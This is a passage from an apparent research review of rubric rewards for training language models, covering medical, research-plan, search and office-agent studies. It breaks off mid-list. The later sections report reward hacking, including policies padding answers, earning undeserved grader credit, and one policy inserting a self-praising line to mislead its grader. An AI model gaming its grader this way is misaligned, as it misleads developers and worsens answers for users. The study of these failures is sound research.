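Other papers from 2026 mostly compare rubric methods with each other. *RubricArmor* (2026) trained three small policies with GRPO on 2,000 requests and compared its rubrics with those of other rubric generators. With the smallest policy, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 6.57% higher than that of the next-best method, from *Chasing the Tail*. *MatrixReward* (2026) compares its method with overall-score judges, tournaments and several ways of weighting criteria. Yazdani and colleagues also used rubric rewards and prompted judges as baselines, as did Yang and colleagues.

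These papers can show which rubric method is best, but not whether a good preference reward model would have done as well with less computation. One newer candidate is Skywork-Reward-V2, a 2025 successor to the Skywork model that beat checklists on AlpacaEval. *OpenRubrics* used it, along with another model, to label medical data and choose training pairs for its rubric system, but did not train a policy with it for comparison.

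## Results in medicine and other expert work

Rubrics should suit professional questions well, because a grader without expert knowledge can take the required facts from the rubric. But researchers rarely use a preference reward model as the baseline for this kind of work. They compare the rubric-trained model with one trained on a judge's overall scores, with the same model before training, or with other companies' models. A gain over the model before training shows that the training worked, but another reward might have worked just as well.

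### Medical and science questions

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on their 20,000 medical prompts and their 20,000 science prompts. Each run lasted 300 GRPO steps, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They tried explicit and implicit aggregation of instance-specific rubrics, as well as three other rewards: a fixed four-item list, an overall score from a judge that saw only the prompt and the answer, and an overall score from one that also saw the reference answer.

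On HealthBench, implicit aggregation beat the plain overall-score judge by up to 31% in relative terms, which would raise a score of 20 to about 26. Its lead over the judge with a reference answer was small. Its lead over the plain judge also varied within the paper. In the comparison of graders described earlier, the relative gain with GPT-4o-mini was only 10%.

Another experiment used HealthBench prompts for training as well as testing. The researchers held out 1,000 prompts and trained on about 3,500 of the others.

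| Training method | Score on held-out prompts |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall score | 23.9% |
| Overall score, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the overall-score judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, bringing the score to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric written without a reference answer added 8.1. A rubric based on the reference answer added 12.0 points, bringing the score to 35.9%. That is less than the other two gains combined, so the two kinds of help overlap. The 4.2-point difference between 31.7% and 35.9% is the fairest estimate of what the rubric format contributes, because both rewards draw on the same reference answers. Rubrics written by physicians did about as well, at 34.8%.

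Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric variant significantly surpasses the judge with a reference answer, but here the difference is 0.3 points. In another of their tests, what appears to be the same setup as their best variant scored 37.2%, so a gap of about a point may be chance. In that test, removing the pitfall criteria did not change the score, removing the category labels raised it to 38.8%, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. The range of criteria therefore seems to have mattered more than their stated importance. The researchers suspect that the pitfall criteria had no effect because a language model is poor at predicting another model's mistakes.

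The fixed list did worse than the instance-specific rubrics in the main experiment. Gunjal and colleagues explain that generic criteria miss the prompt's specific requirements and the common mistakes in answering it. For example, one item on the list is whether the answer is free of factual errors, which a grader can judge only with the relevant medical knowledge. The list's coarse scoring may also have mattered. Four equally weighted yes/no items allow only five different rewards, so many of the 16 answers to a prompt must tie, and GRPO cannot learn to prefer one tied answer over another. The instance-specific rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average, with unequal weights. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

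GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, although OpenAI's own version of the test uses GPT-4.1. If a policy learns habits that GPT-4o-mini wrongly rewards, those habits will also raise its test score. The policies trained on overall scores had the same grader, so this doesn't necessarily favour rubrics, but it makes the absolute scores unreliable.

GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and a program can usually identify which option a model chose. Gunjal and colleagues report a relative gain of up to 7% on it over the overall-score judge. They ran each model ten times and shuffled the options to cancel any preference for a particular letter. A policy cannot raise this score by including phrases that a rubric grader likes, so the gain is evidence that training improved the answers themselves.

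The GPQA result is weaker evidence for rubrics in open-ended work. The researchers chose science prompts to match GPQA's subject areas. Where a question had a correct option, they told the rubric writer to include it as a criterion, so part of the rubric for those questions is a verifiable reward. They did not train a policy on that check alone. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that rubric training carries over to tests of expert reasoning, in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 1,000 to 3,000 prompts.

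### A medical model built around rubrics

*Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a much larger effort. Baichuan-M2 is a medical model with 32 billion parameters, built on Qwen2.5-32B-Base. Its developers first continued the base model's training on medical and general text, then fine-tuned it on two million examples, about a fifth of them medical. Reinforcement learning followed in three stages:

1. Tasks with a single correct answer, in mathematics, programming and medicine, with a rule-based reward.
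2. Open-ended medical questions, with a rubric reward.
3. Conversations with a simulated patient, also with a rubric reward.

To produce enough rubrics, medical experts defined the dimensions of a good answer, such as diagnostic accuracy and empathy, and a language model drafted criteria for each case. Clinicians chose the criteria that fitted the case and gave each a weight from -10 to 10. Language models expanded these examples into a larger set. The team used this set to train a separate model, which wrote rubrics while the main model was being trained.

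On 100 test cases, that model's rubrics were consistent with the clinicians' choices 92.7% of the time. This measure is lenient because GPT-4.1 counted two criteria as consistent if they concerned the same dimension, so a criterion requiring the wrong diagnosis could in principle match one requiring the right diagnosis.

The team ran into the problem in the sodium bicarbonate example, where a "yes" on a pitfall counts against the answer. When asked whether an answer met a negative criterion, the grader often judged whether the answer was good instead of whether it had the fault. Giving the grader separate instructions for positive and negative criteria made its verdicts more reliable.

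Rubric training also made answers longer, because the policy learned to cover as much as possible. To counter this, the developers added a bonus of $4/\sqrt{L}$ for an answer of $L$ tokens to the rubric reward, which lies between 0 and 1. The bonus is 0.2 for a 400-token answer and 0.1 for a 1,600-token answer. It applies only when a group's rubric scores are already high, and only to answers above a cut-off within the group. The cut-off is the 80th percentile in the paper's text but the 20th in its formula, which would let most of the group qualify. In the team's tests on part of HealthBench, answers became shorter while scores kept rising.

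The simulated patients combine real medical records, stripped of identifying details, with invented personalities and circumstances. A patient with little money, for example, often resists expensive treatment. The rubric writer reads a section of the dialogue and writes criteria for the model's next reply. These criteria can therefore reward a question that is useful at that point in the conversation, which nobody could have predicted when writing a rubric in advance.

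Baichuan-M2 scored 34.7 on HealthBench Hard in September 2025. According to its developers, the only other model to score above 32 was GPT-5, with 46.2. Baichuan-M2 also beat OpenAI's o3 and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model almost four times its size. Its scores by theme ranged from 48.0 for awareness of medical context to 74.6 for emergency referrals.

These comparisons show that a fairly small model trained partly with rubrics could compete with the leading models of the time. They don't show how much the rubrics contributed, because the other developers' finished models also differ from Baichuan-M2 in base model, data and training. The training criteria also resemble HealthBench's in form, including the range of the weights. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025), which presents a medical model based on Qwen3-32B,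 likewise uses HealthBench as its main test.

Baichuan's comparison dates from September 2025. OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, so GPT-5's score of 46.2 does not show how well today's leading models perform.

### Research plans

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to plan research and then asked human experts to judge the plans. Research plans are hard to reward automatically because the obvious test is to carry out the research, which is slow and expensive.

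The researchers took their rubrics from published papers. Llama 4 Maverick read each paper and produced up to three samples, each with a research goal, 15 criteria for a good plan and a reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 cut each list to ten criteria and chose the best sample from each paper. One goal is to design a system that rewrites software documentation so that language models can use the tools it describes. Some of its criteria repeat requirements stated in the goal, such as full automation. Others add requirements the goal doesn't state, such as a rule for when to stop revising. The training set for machine learning contains 6,872 goals, each from a different paper.

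The policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and a frozen copy of the same model acted as the grader. The grader received the rubric and the reference solution, while the policy received only the goal. For each criterion, the grader listed which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan violated, such as being specific, justifying its choices and avoiding needless cost. A criterion counted as met only if the list was empty. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words or was in the wrong format. Goel and colleagues set the word limit because early runs produced much longer plans.

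Twenty-five machine learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared the trained and untrained models' plans for 100 goals. Three experts judged the plans for each goal and had 45 minutes per comparison, or 225 hours in all. The table shows how often they preferred the trained model's plan.

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
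| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is the sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which is clearer to execute? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The margin of error for the overall preference is 5.3 points. On the goals where all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 to 2. The average rating rose moderately, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts were also lenient when they applied the rubrics themselves, judging that the trained model met 79.8% of the criteria and the untrained model 73.8%.

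The two losses fit the way the reward works. A plan can satisfy more criteria by adding experiments and controls, which makes it sounder but harder to carry out. One of the seven guidelines was meant to discourage unnecessary effort, but the grader applied it badly. Plans became more cost-efficient during training according to the grader, but less cost-efficient according to Claude Sonnet 4.

The two graders' total scores also diverged after about 120 steps. The training grader's scores kept rising while Claude's stopped rising, and later plans contained unnecessary detail. The researchers therefore used the version from step 100. They could do this because they had a stronger model to check the grader. They note that a developer training a frontier model would need human experts instead.

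Smaller experiments with Qwen3-4B tested the parts of the method. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the plans by the share of criteria met.

| Training | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions | 3.4% |
| Full rubric reward | 29.7% |
| Full reward without the instance-specific criteria | 20.9% |
| Full reward without the seven guidelines | 19.8% |

Removing the fixed list of guidelines hurt as much as removing the criteria written for the goal, so a fixed list can help when combined with a rubric for the specific task, even if it performs poorly alone. But the test favours the full method, because Claude scored with both lists and the reduced versions were trained on only one. Fine-tuning on reference solutions made the model worse, and it had also ranked last in the HealthBench experiment. The fine-tuned model copied the style of the solutions but often ignored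 explicit requirements.

Goel and colleagues also trained models on goals from medical papers and from recent preprints in eight quantitative fields. Three leading language models judged their plans with rubrics, and the reported relative gains over the untrained model were 12% to 22%. The medically trained model also improved by 15% on machine learning goals, which suggests that it learned general planning habits. The model jury is a weak substitute for experts, though, because its agreement with the human majority on the machine learning goals had a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

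### Search queries for financial services

An investment adviser's search tool has to find the right passage in a large collection of documents, often from a badly worded question. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) address this problem at the investment company Vanguard by having a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, rewrite the user's question as a search query. But they trained and tested the model on Natural Questions, a public set of general-knowledge questions, so the results provide little evidence about how well the method works in finance.

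The team begins with the way GRPO handles a pass/fail reward. If each of $G$ answers succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all of them succeed or all fail is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

When all the answers in a group fail, every advantage is zero. With eight answers and a 10% success rate, this happens 43% of the time, so the policy often learns nothing from the hardest prompts.

Expert judgment enters through about 100 rewritten queries. Annotators graded how well each one worked and explained why, and the team condensed the explanations into a single rubric for all questions. It has four criteria: keeping the user's intent, naming the key entities, being specific, and being well formed. A judge model scores each from 0 to 2. The full reward is

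$$R=a\,R_{\text{retrieval}}+(1-a)\,R_{\text{rubric}},$$

where $R_{\text{retrieval}}$ depends mainly on how high the passages containing the known answer appear in the results. The team tried values of $a$ from 0.55 to 0.85, so the rubric always had less than half the weight.

In the table, Recall@3 is the share of about 9,000 test questions for which one of the top three passages contains the answer. The last column is the share of groups in which the rewards differed before training.

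| Method | Recall@3 | Groups with different rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.91% | |
| Rewriting by prompting alone | 67.90% | |
| GRPO with a pass/fail reward | 67.96% | 6.5% |
| GRPO with a stepped retrieval reward | 68.54% | 17.5% |
| GRPO with the graded retrieval reward | 71.94% | 41.4% |
| The same with the rubric added | 74.00% | 44.6% |

The abstract reports an improvement of up to 6% over the policy trained with a pass/fail reward. That policy did worse than leaving the original question unchanged, and the policy trained with graded rewards beat the original question by only 2.1 points. The two training runs also differed in more than the reward, because the team resampled groups with identical rewards only when it trained with graded rewards.

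The comparison between the last two rows is fairer because adding the rubric hardly changed how many groups had different rewards. It still raised Recall@3 by 2.1 points. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a graded reward keeps training going, while the rubric guides it in a useful direction. All three values of $a$ gave results between 73.6% and 74.0%, so a lucky choice of weight cannot explain the gain.

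In another test, the team trained some policies on the top ten passages and tested them on the top three. With the retrieval reward alone, Recall@3 fell to 69.0%, lower than with no rewriting, while the policies trained with the rubric lost at most 0.4 points. The rubric may have helped because it judges the query itself and so does not tie the policy to one cut-off.

### Office work and unfamiliar tools

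Researchers at the data company Surge AI used criteria written by experts, first for complex requests and then for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* describes training Qwen3-4B on about 900 requests, mostly for business writing, scheduling and similar work. Each request had 10 to 40 criteria, and the reward was the share of them that GPT-5-mini judged the response to meet.

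After training, the small model met an average of 73.4% of the criteria on held-out requests, up from 57.9%. Qwen3-235B, which is about 60 times as large and had no such training, scored 73.9%. The small model was trained on requests and rubrics from the same experts who supplied the held-out ones, so the near-tie applies to this kind of task, not to the models' general ability.

The trained model also improved on two tests made by other groups. Its score rose from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge. MultiChallenge tests long conversations, although the training requests were single messages. The researchers suggest that tracking many requirements takes the same skill whether they arrive together or over several turns. They ran the training only once, and both tests use models to grade responses against rubrics or similar criteria.

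In work on agents, researchers trained GLM 4.6, a model with 355 billion parameters, to handle customer support in CoreCraft, a simulated company. They did not use the other three tests in the table for training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft, held-out tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| BFCL Parallel, calling software functions | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail, customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% |
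| Toolathlon, long tasks with many tools | 18.8% | 25.6% |

Toolathlon is the furthest from the training tasks, since it includes managing servers and grading coursework. The model solved 17.6% of its tasks in all three attempts, up from 9.3% before training. The baseline in every row is the untrained model, so the experiment does not show whether a simple pass/fail reward in the same simulated company would have done as well.

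In a follow-up, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained separate versions of a newer 120-billion-parameter model on five sets of expert-built tasks. Two of the sets concern office work. In one, the model answers questions about professional PDF documents, and in the other it handles requests inside a simulated company with mail, calendars and files.

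The document reward is

$$R=\frac{c+0.5\,a}{1.5},$$

where $c$ is the share of criteria met and $a$ is 1 if the answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. With 20 criteria, an answer that meets 18 earns 0.60, one that meets 19 earns 0.63 and one that meets all 20 earns 1. Completing the list is therefore worth 11 times as much as any earlier criterion.

In the simulated company, the rubric also lists things the model must not change. If the model leaves them alone, its reward is essentially $c$, the share of requirements it meets. If it changes any of them, the reward becomes $0.25c-0.25$, which is never above zero. Meeting other requirements therefore can't make up for a serious violation, as it did in the sodium bicarbonate example, where the dangerous dose ranked above the safe one.

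Mehta and Chen tested a model before and after training in a simulated company, using AutomationBench, a set of 600 office tasks from another group. A task counts as passed only if a program finds that the final state of the simulated software meets every requirement. The trained model passed 27.5% of tasks, compared with 14.8% for the untrained model. In one finance task, the model had to send account statements according to company policy, and a message in the inbox set a minimum balance. The untrained model never opened the inbox and sent a statement to a client who owed less than the minimum. The trained model read the message first and sent only the correct statement.

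The version trained on documents had never used such software, yet it passed 21.5% of tasks, against 13.5% for its own baseline. It searched more thoroughly for the data it needed. But it also broke a rule in 40.0% of tasks, up from 34.7%, while the version trained in the simulated company broke one in 32.5%, down from 37.3%. This fits the difference in their rewards, since only the simulated company penalised forbidden changes.

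On GDP.pdf, Surge AI's own test of document work, the share of tasks on which the model met every criterion rose from 10.4% to 24.2%. GPT-6.1 Sol graded the answers in both training and testing with the same instructions. Language models audited the test's expert-written criteria and judged 49 of them faulty. With corrected rubrics, the scores were 12.4% and 31.0%, so the faults had made the gain look smaller. On most of the tests, the trained versions wrote 1.2 to 2.1 times as much text per attempt as the untrained model, which may explain some of their improvement.

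### Experts, fixed answers and other rubrics

The studies differ in how they judged whether the trained model was better. Some relied on physicians or researchers, whose judgment is the most direct evidence of quality in open-ended work. Others used a program that checks against a known answer, which is harder to exploit but covers fewer kinds of tasks. Others used a second rubric, which may reward the same features as the one used in training.

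| Evidence | Task | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Machine learning research plans | Untrained model |
| Fixed answers or program checks | GPQA-Diamond science questions | Overall-score judge |
| | Search on Natural Questions | Same reward without the rubric |
| | Office tasks in AutomationBench | Untrained model |
| Another rubric | HealthBench, 7B policy | Overall-score judges |
| | HealthBench, Baichuan-M2 | Other developers' models |
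| | Research plans in medicine and other sciences | Untrained model |
| | Document questions in GDP.pdf | Untrained model |

Medicine has the most rubric-trained models, but the evidence for them here comes from HealthBench, which is also scored by rubric. Human experts compared finished answers only for machine learning plans. Experts or programs confirmed some gains, but none of these were gains over a preference reward model.

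## Whether a higher rubric score means a better answer

A policy can raise its rubric score without writing better answers. The grader can mistakenly give it credit for criteria its answers do not meet. Its answers can also meet the criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric does not cover. A more accurate grader would prevent the first problem but not the second.

Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. For each subject they used two graders in turn, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger but more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. As a reference panel, three leading models that were not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6)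 then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. GPT-4o-mini is a realistic choice of grader, since Gunjal and colleagues also trained with it.

### Credit for criteria that the answer does not meet

A rising training score can reflect real improvement, undeserved credit or both. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the policy had just begun to satisfy. Every 25 training steps, they collected answers to 300 test prompts. Let $N_{ik}=1$ if the training grader credits criterion $k$ of prompt $i$ now but did not do so 25 steps earlier, and let $J_{ik}=1$ if all three panel judges reject it. With $w_{ik}$ for the criterion's weight, the exploitation rate is

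$$\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}\,J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}}.$$

If the grader newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and every judge on the panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A credit doesn't count toward the rate if even one judge accepts it, so the researchers treat the rate as a lower bound.

The table shows the rate for the four runs, along with how each grader compared with the panel's majority on the untrained model's answers.

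| Grader | Subject | Agreement with panel | Verdicts giving undeserved credit | Exploitation rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | rises from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

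Before training, about one in ten of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts gave undeserved credit. By the end of training, nearly two thirds of the newly gained credit was undeserved. The undeserved share of credit starts high because the untrained model's answers meet only about a quarter of the criteria, so wrong credits are already numerous compared with correct ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which graded research plans for Goel and colleagues, did far worse in the comparison with the panel, giving undeserved credit in 37.1% of its medical verdicts.

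The problem also occurred in larger policies. When the researchers trained 14B and 32B versions on the medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini, the rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Part of the rise may occur because the policy has stopped improving. It then earns few new credits for better answers, and many of its other new credits come from chance differences between answers and from grading errors. This would raise the rate even if the policy had learned nothing new about the grader, but it does not explain why GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and was 0.360 at step 450.

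HealthBench provides an outside check. The untrained policy scored 0.214 on 1,000 of its prompts. Training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader raised the score to 0.293 at step 200, but it fell to 0.277 by step 450. Training with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger grader, raised it to 0.319 at step 350, and it was 0.316 at step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the decline under GPT-4o-mini erased 25% of the gain, although their scores give about 19%. Even the weaker grader improved the policy, and training for too long reversed only a small part of the improvement.

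In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a steeper fall. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and every 20 steps they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to test prompts. On HealthBench Hard, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave climbed to 72%. On ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, the score Claude gave fell from 67.5% to about 46%. By then, every science answer ran to the length limit, and late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. A constant difference in strictness between the two graders would not make one score fall while the other rose.

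To find out how graders go wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each of 53,447 undeserved credits. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into three kinds, illustrated here with the sodium bicarbonate rubric:

- **Partial satisfaction (36.0%).** The criterion has several parts, and the grader accepts an answer that meets only some. For example, an answer shows the steps to 780 mEq but never gives the lower dose, and the grader credits a criterion that requires both.
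- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The grader infers something that the answer leaves out. An answer recommends 150 mEq without giving a reason, and the grader credits it with explaining why only a partial correction comes first.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The grader accepts a related idea in place of the required one. An answer mentions that the dose depends on body weight, and the grader credits it with applying the formula.

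GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both graders, in both subjects and throughout training. The grading instructions already said to mark a criterion as unmet if any part of it was missing, so a clearer prompt may not help much. Splitting compound criteria, as *Chasing the Tail* recommends, would leave fewer criteria that an answer could partly meet.

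### Knowing when to stop

Checking every criterion with three leading models is too expensive for many developers. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no grader, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's own instructions and sample ten answers to each prompt. They then compare how probable each answer is under the policy with and without the rubric:

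$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\big[\ell(y\mid x)-\ell(y\mid x,C)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, $y$ an answer, $x$ the prompt and $C$ the rubric. The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote these answers with the rubric in view. If every token had a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, $\Delta$ would be $\ln(0.40/0.50)=-0.22$. As $\Delta$ approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers come to resemble those it writes when it can read the rubric.

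Those answers are a useful target because even the untrained policy follows a rubric well when it has one. The panel scored it 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science when its instructions included the rubric. The policies trained with GPT-4o-mini answered without the rubric and never scored above 0.38 in medicine or 0.36 in science.

Across the four runs, $\Delta$ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training grader's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it could not be used to detect the panel's peak. For the three sizes of medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, stopping at the peak of $\Delta$ would have lost at most 0.13% of the best panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the peak of the training reward. Ignoring $\Delta$ would therefore have made little difference in these runs.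 $\Delta$ would matter more in a run like the science one in *Rubric Dropout*, but nobody has tested it there.

The gap also cannot show that the rubric is a poor guide to answer quality, because it measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble answers written to satisfy that rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, $\Delta$ kept improving until the end of training, yet judges who did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model.

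### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the untrained model on 500 prompts. A panel of three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%.

The judges without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7, both overall and on five qualities. The researchers repeated the test on HealthBench prompts.

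| Quality | Main test, before | Main test, after | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Training made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The disagreement between grading with rubrics and judging without them was milder on HealthBench. Of the prompts on which both methods produced a winner, the trained model won 68% with rubrics, and the untrained model won 57% without them.

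Overall ratings fell less when the training grader was stronger, but they still fell. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the science run with the stronger grader, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons judged without a rubric.

The judges without rubrics were not entirely neutral, because they were told to pay special attention to false claims and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Two of the five qualities, conciseness and relevance, penalise padding. The correctness scale counts errors, so a longer answer loses more points than a shorter one with the same proportion of false claims. In JudgmentBench, by contrast, lawyers who compared answers without a rubric favoured longer ones. Part of the preference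 for the untrained model may therefore come from what the judges were asked to value, even if those criteria are reasonable for medical advice.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics caused the decline by rewarding answers for what they include. They sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards the presence of something, such as a specific fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6% depends on the absence of a fault, such as a false statement or an invented eligibility rule. Faults are harder to cover than required facts because a rubric's author can hardly list every way in which an answer could mislead.

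During training, the weighted share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. The share rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The weighted share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The researchers also followed individual prompts through training. As the policy met more presence criteria for a prompt, its answers tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20), but the proportion of claims that were incorrect showed almost no correlation (-0.01). This suggests that the policy made more errors because it made more claims, not because each claim was less reliable, though the extra errors are still bad for patients.

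These correlations do not prove that the balance of criteria caused the decline. A direct test would be to retrain the policy with added penalties or different weights. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effect on HealthBench to its more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to absences. This balance could help explain why the rubric verdicts on HealthBench were closer to the overall judgments, but it cannot explain why the overall ratings fell less, because the policy was not trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the judges who gave those ratings did not see them.

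### How far the judges agree with people

All of these comparisons use models as the reference judges. To check them, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. They report macro-F1, which averages a grader's accuracy at identifying the criteria an answer meets and its accuracy at identifying those the answer fails. Perfect agreement scores 100.

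| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |

The panel's agreement scores fall within the range that HealthBench reported between human raters, so a model that differs from one physician is not necessarily wrong. But the panel members are barely better than GPT-OSS-120B at matching the experts, and each agrees with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, so they may share some mistakes. When GPT-OSS-120B gives credit for a criterion and the panel doesn't, an expert might agree with either. The evidence that GPT-4o-mini grades badly is stronger, because it also agrees less with people.

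The experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which were not trained against these graders. Agreement could be lower on answers from a model that was trained against a grader. The researchers also ran each training configuration only once, so their error margins reflect the choice of test prompts but not chance variation between training runs.

### Better graders and checks by program

One remedy is to train the grader on human verdicts. Researchers at Meta did this in *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) after their policy learned to add lines such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" to mislead the grader. Annotators checked answers against rubrics and explained each verdict. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick as the grader on about 5,000 prompts with these verdicts, then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 14,000, rewarding verdicts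 that matched the annotators'.

On held-out examples, the grader's agreement with people (F1) rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after fine-tuning and to 0.728 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.723 for OpenAI's o3-mini. A developer can therefore train a grader to match a strong reasoning model, but only with a large set of human verdicts.

He and colleagues also added two criteria to every rubric. One forbids odd additions such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires a complete final sentence. They report that these criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they give examples rather than a count of how often the problem occurred. Both criteria target tricks the team had already noticed, so they offer less protection against new ones. The full method raised the share of AdvancedIF answers that met every criterion from 51.4% to 58.1%, and the MultiChallenge score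 from 37.4 to 40.3.

Another remedy is to have a program check as many of the criteria as possible. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. If a criterion requires the correct time on a clock, for example, a language model extracts the time from the answer and a program compares it with the known value. The extracting model does not see the known value or the image, because it might copy the value or work out the time from the image. A language model scores criteria that need interpretation as 0, 0.5 or 1, also without seeing the image.

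The team tested the grader on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 deliberately faulty ones. The last four columns of the table show how often the grader gave undeserved credit to each kind of faulty answer.

| Version | Accuracy on ordinary answers | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
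| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Known values visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No checks by program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The programs lower the rate of undeserved credit on every kind of faulty answer, but the grader was slightly more accurate without them on ordinary answers. A developer who tested only ordinary answers would see no reason to use them. Their protection against undeserved credit is modest because a language model still has to extract the value. The reference verdicts also came from leading models, not people.

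Across 15 tests, the trained policy averaged 77.7 to 78.2, depending on the training data. A policy trained with a verifiable reward averaged 76.4 to 77.4, and the untrained model averaged 73.5. Yu and colleagues selected the checkpoint from each run with the highest average on these same tests, so both sets of trained scores are somewhat inflated.

### Gates for serious failures

Even when every criterion is judged correctly, an answer can make up the points it loses for a serious failure, such as answer B's dangerous dose in the sodium bicarbonate example, by meeting many other criteria. A gate prevents this by withholding most or all of the reward when an answer fails a crucial requirement.

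Yu and colleagues set the reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria are only partly met. Otherwise the answer earns the usual weighted sum. Under this rule, B would earn nothing because of its dose. But D would also earn nothing, because it omits the formula, which the rubric treats as essential too. A and C would keep their scores of 17/22 and 22/22, giving these advantages:

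- A: +0.73
- B: -0.98
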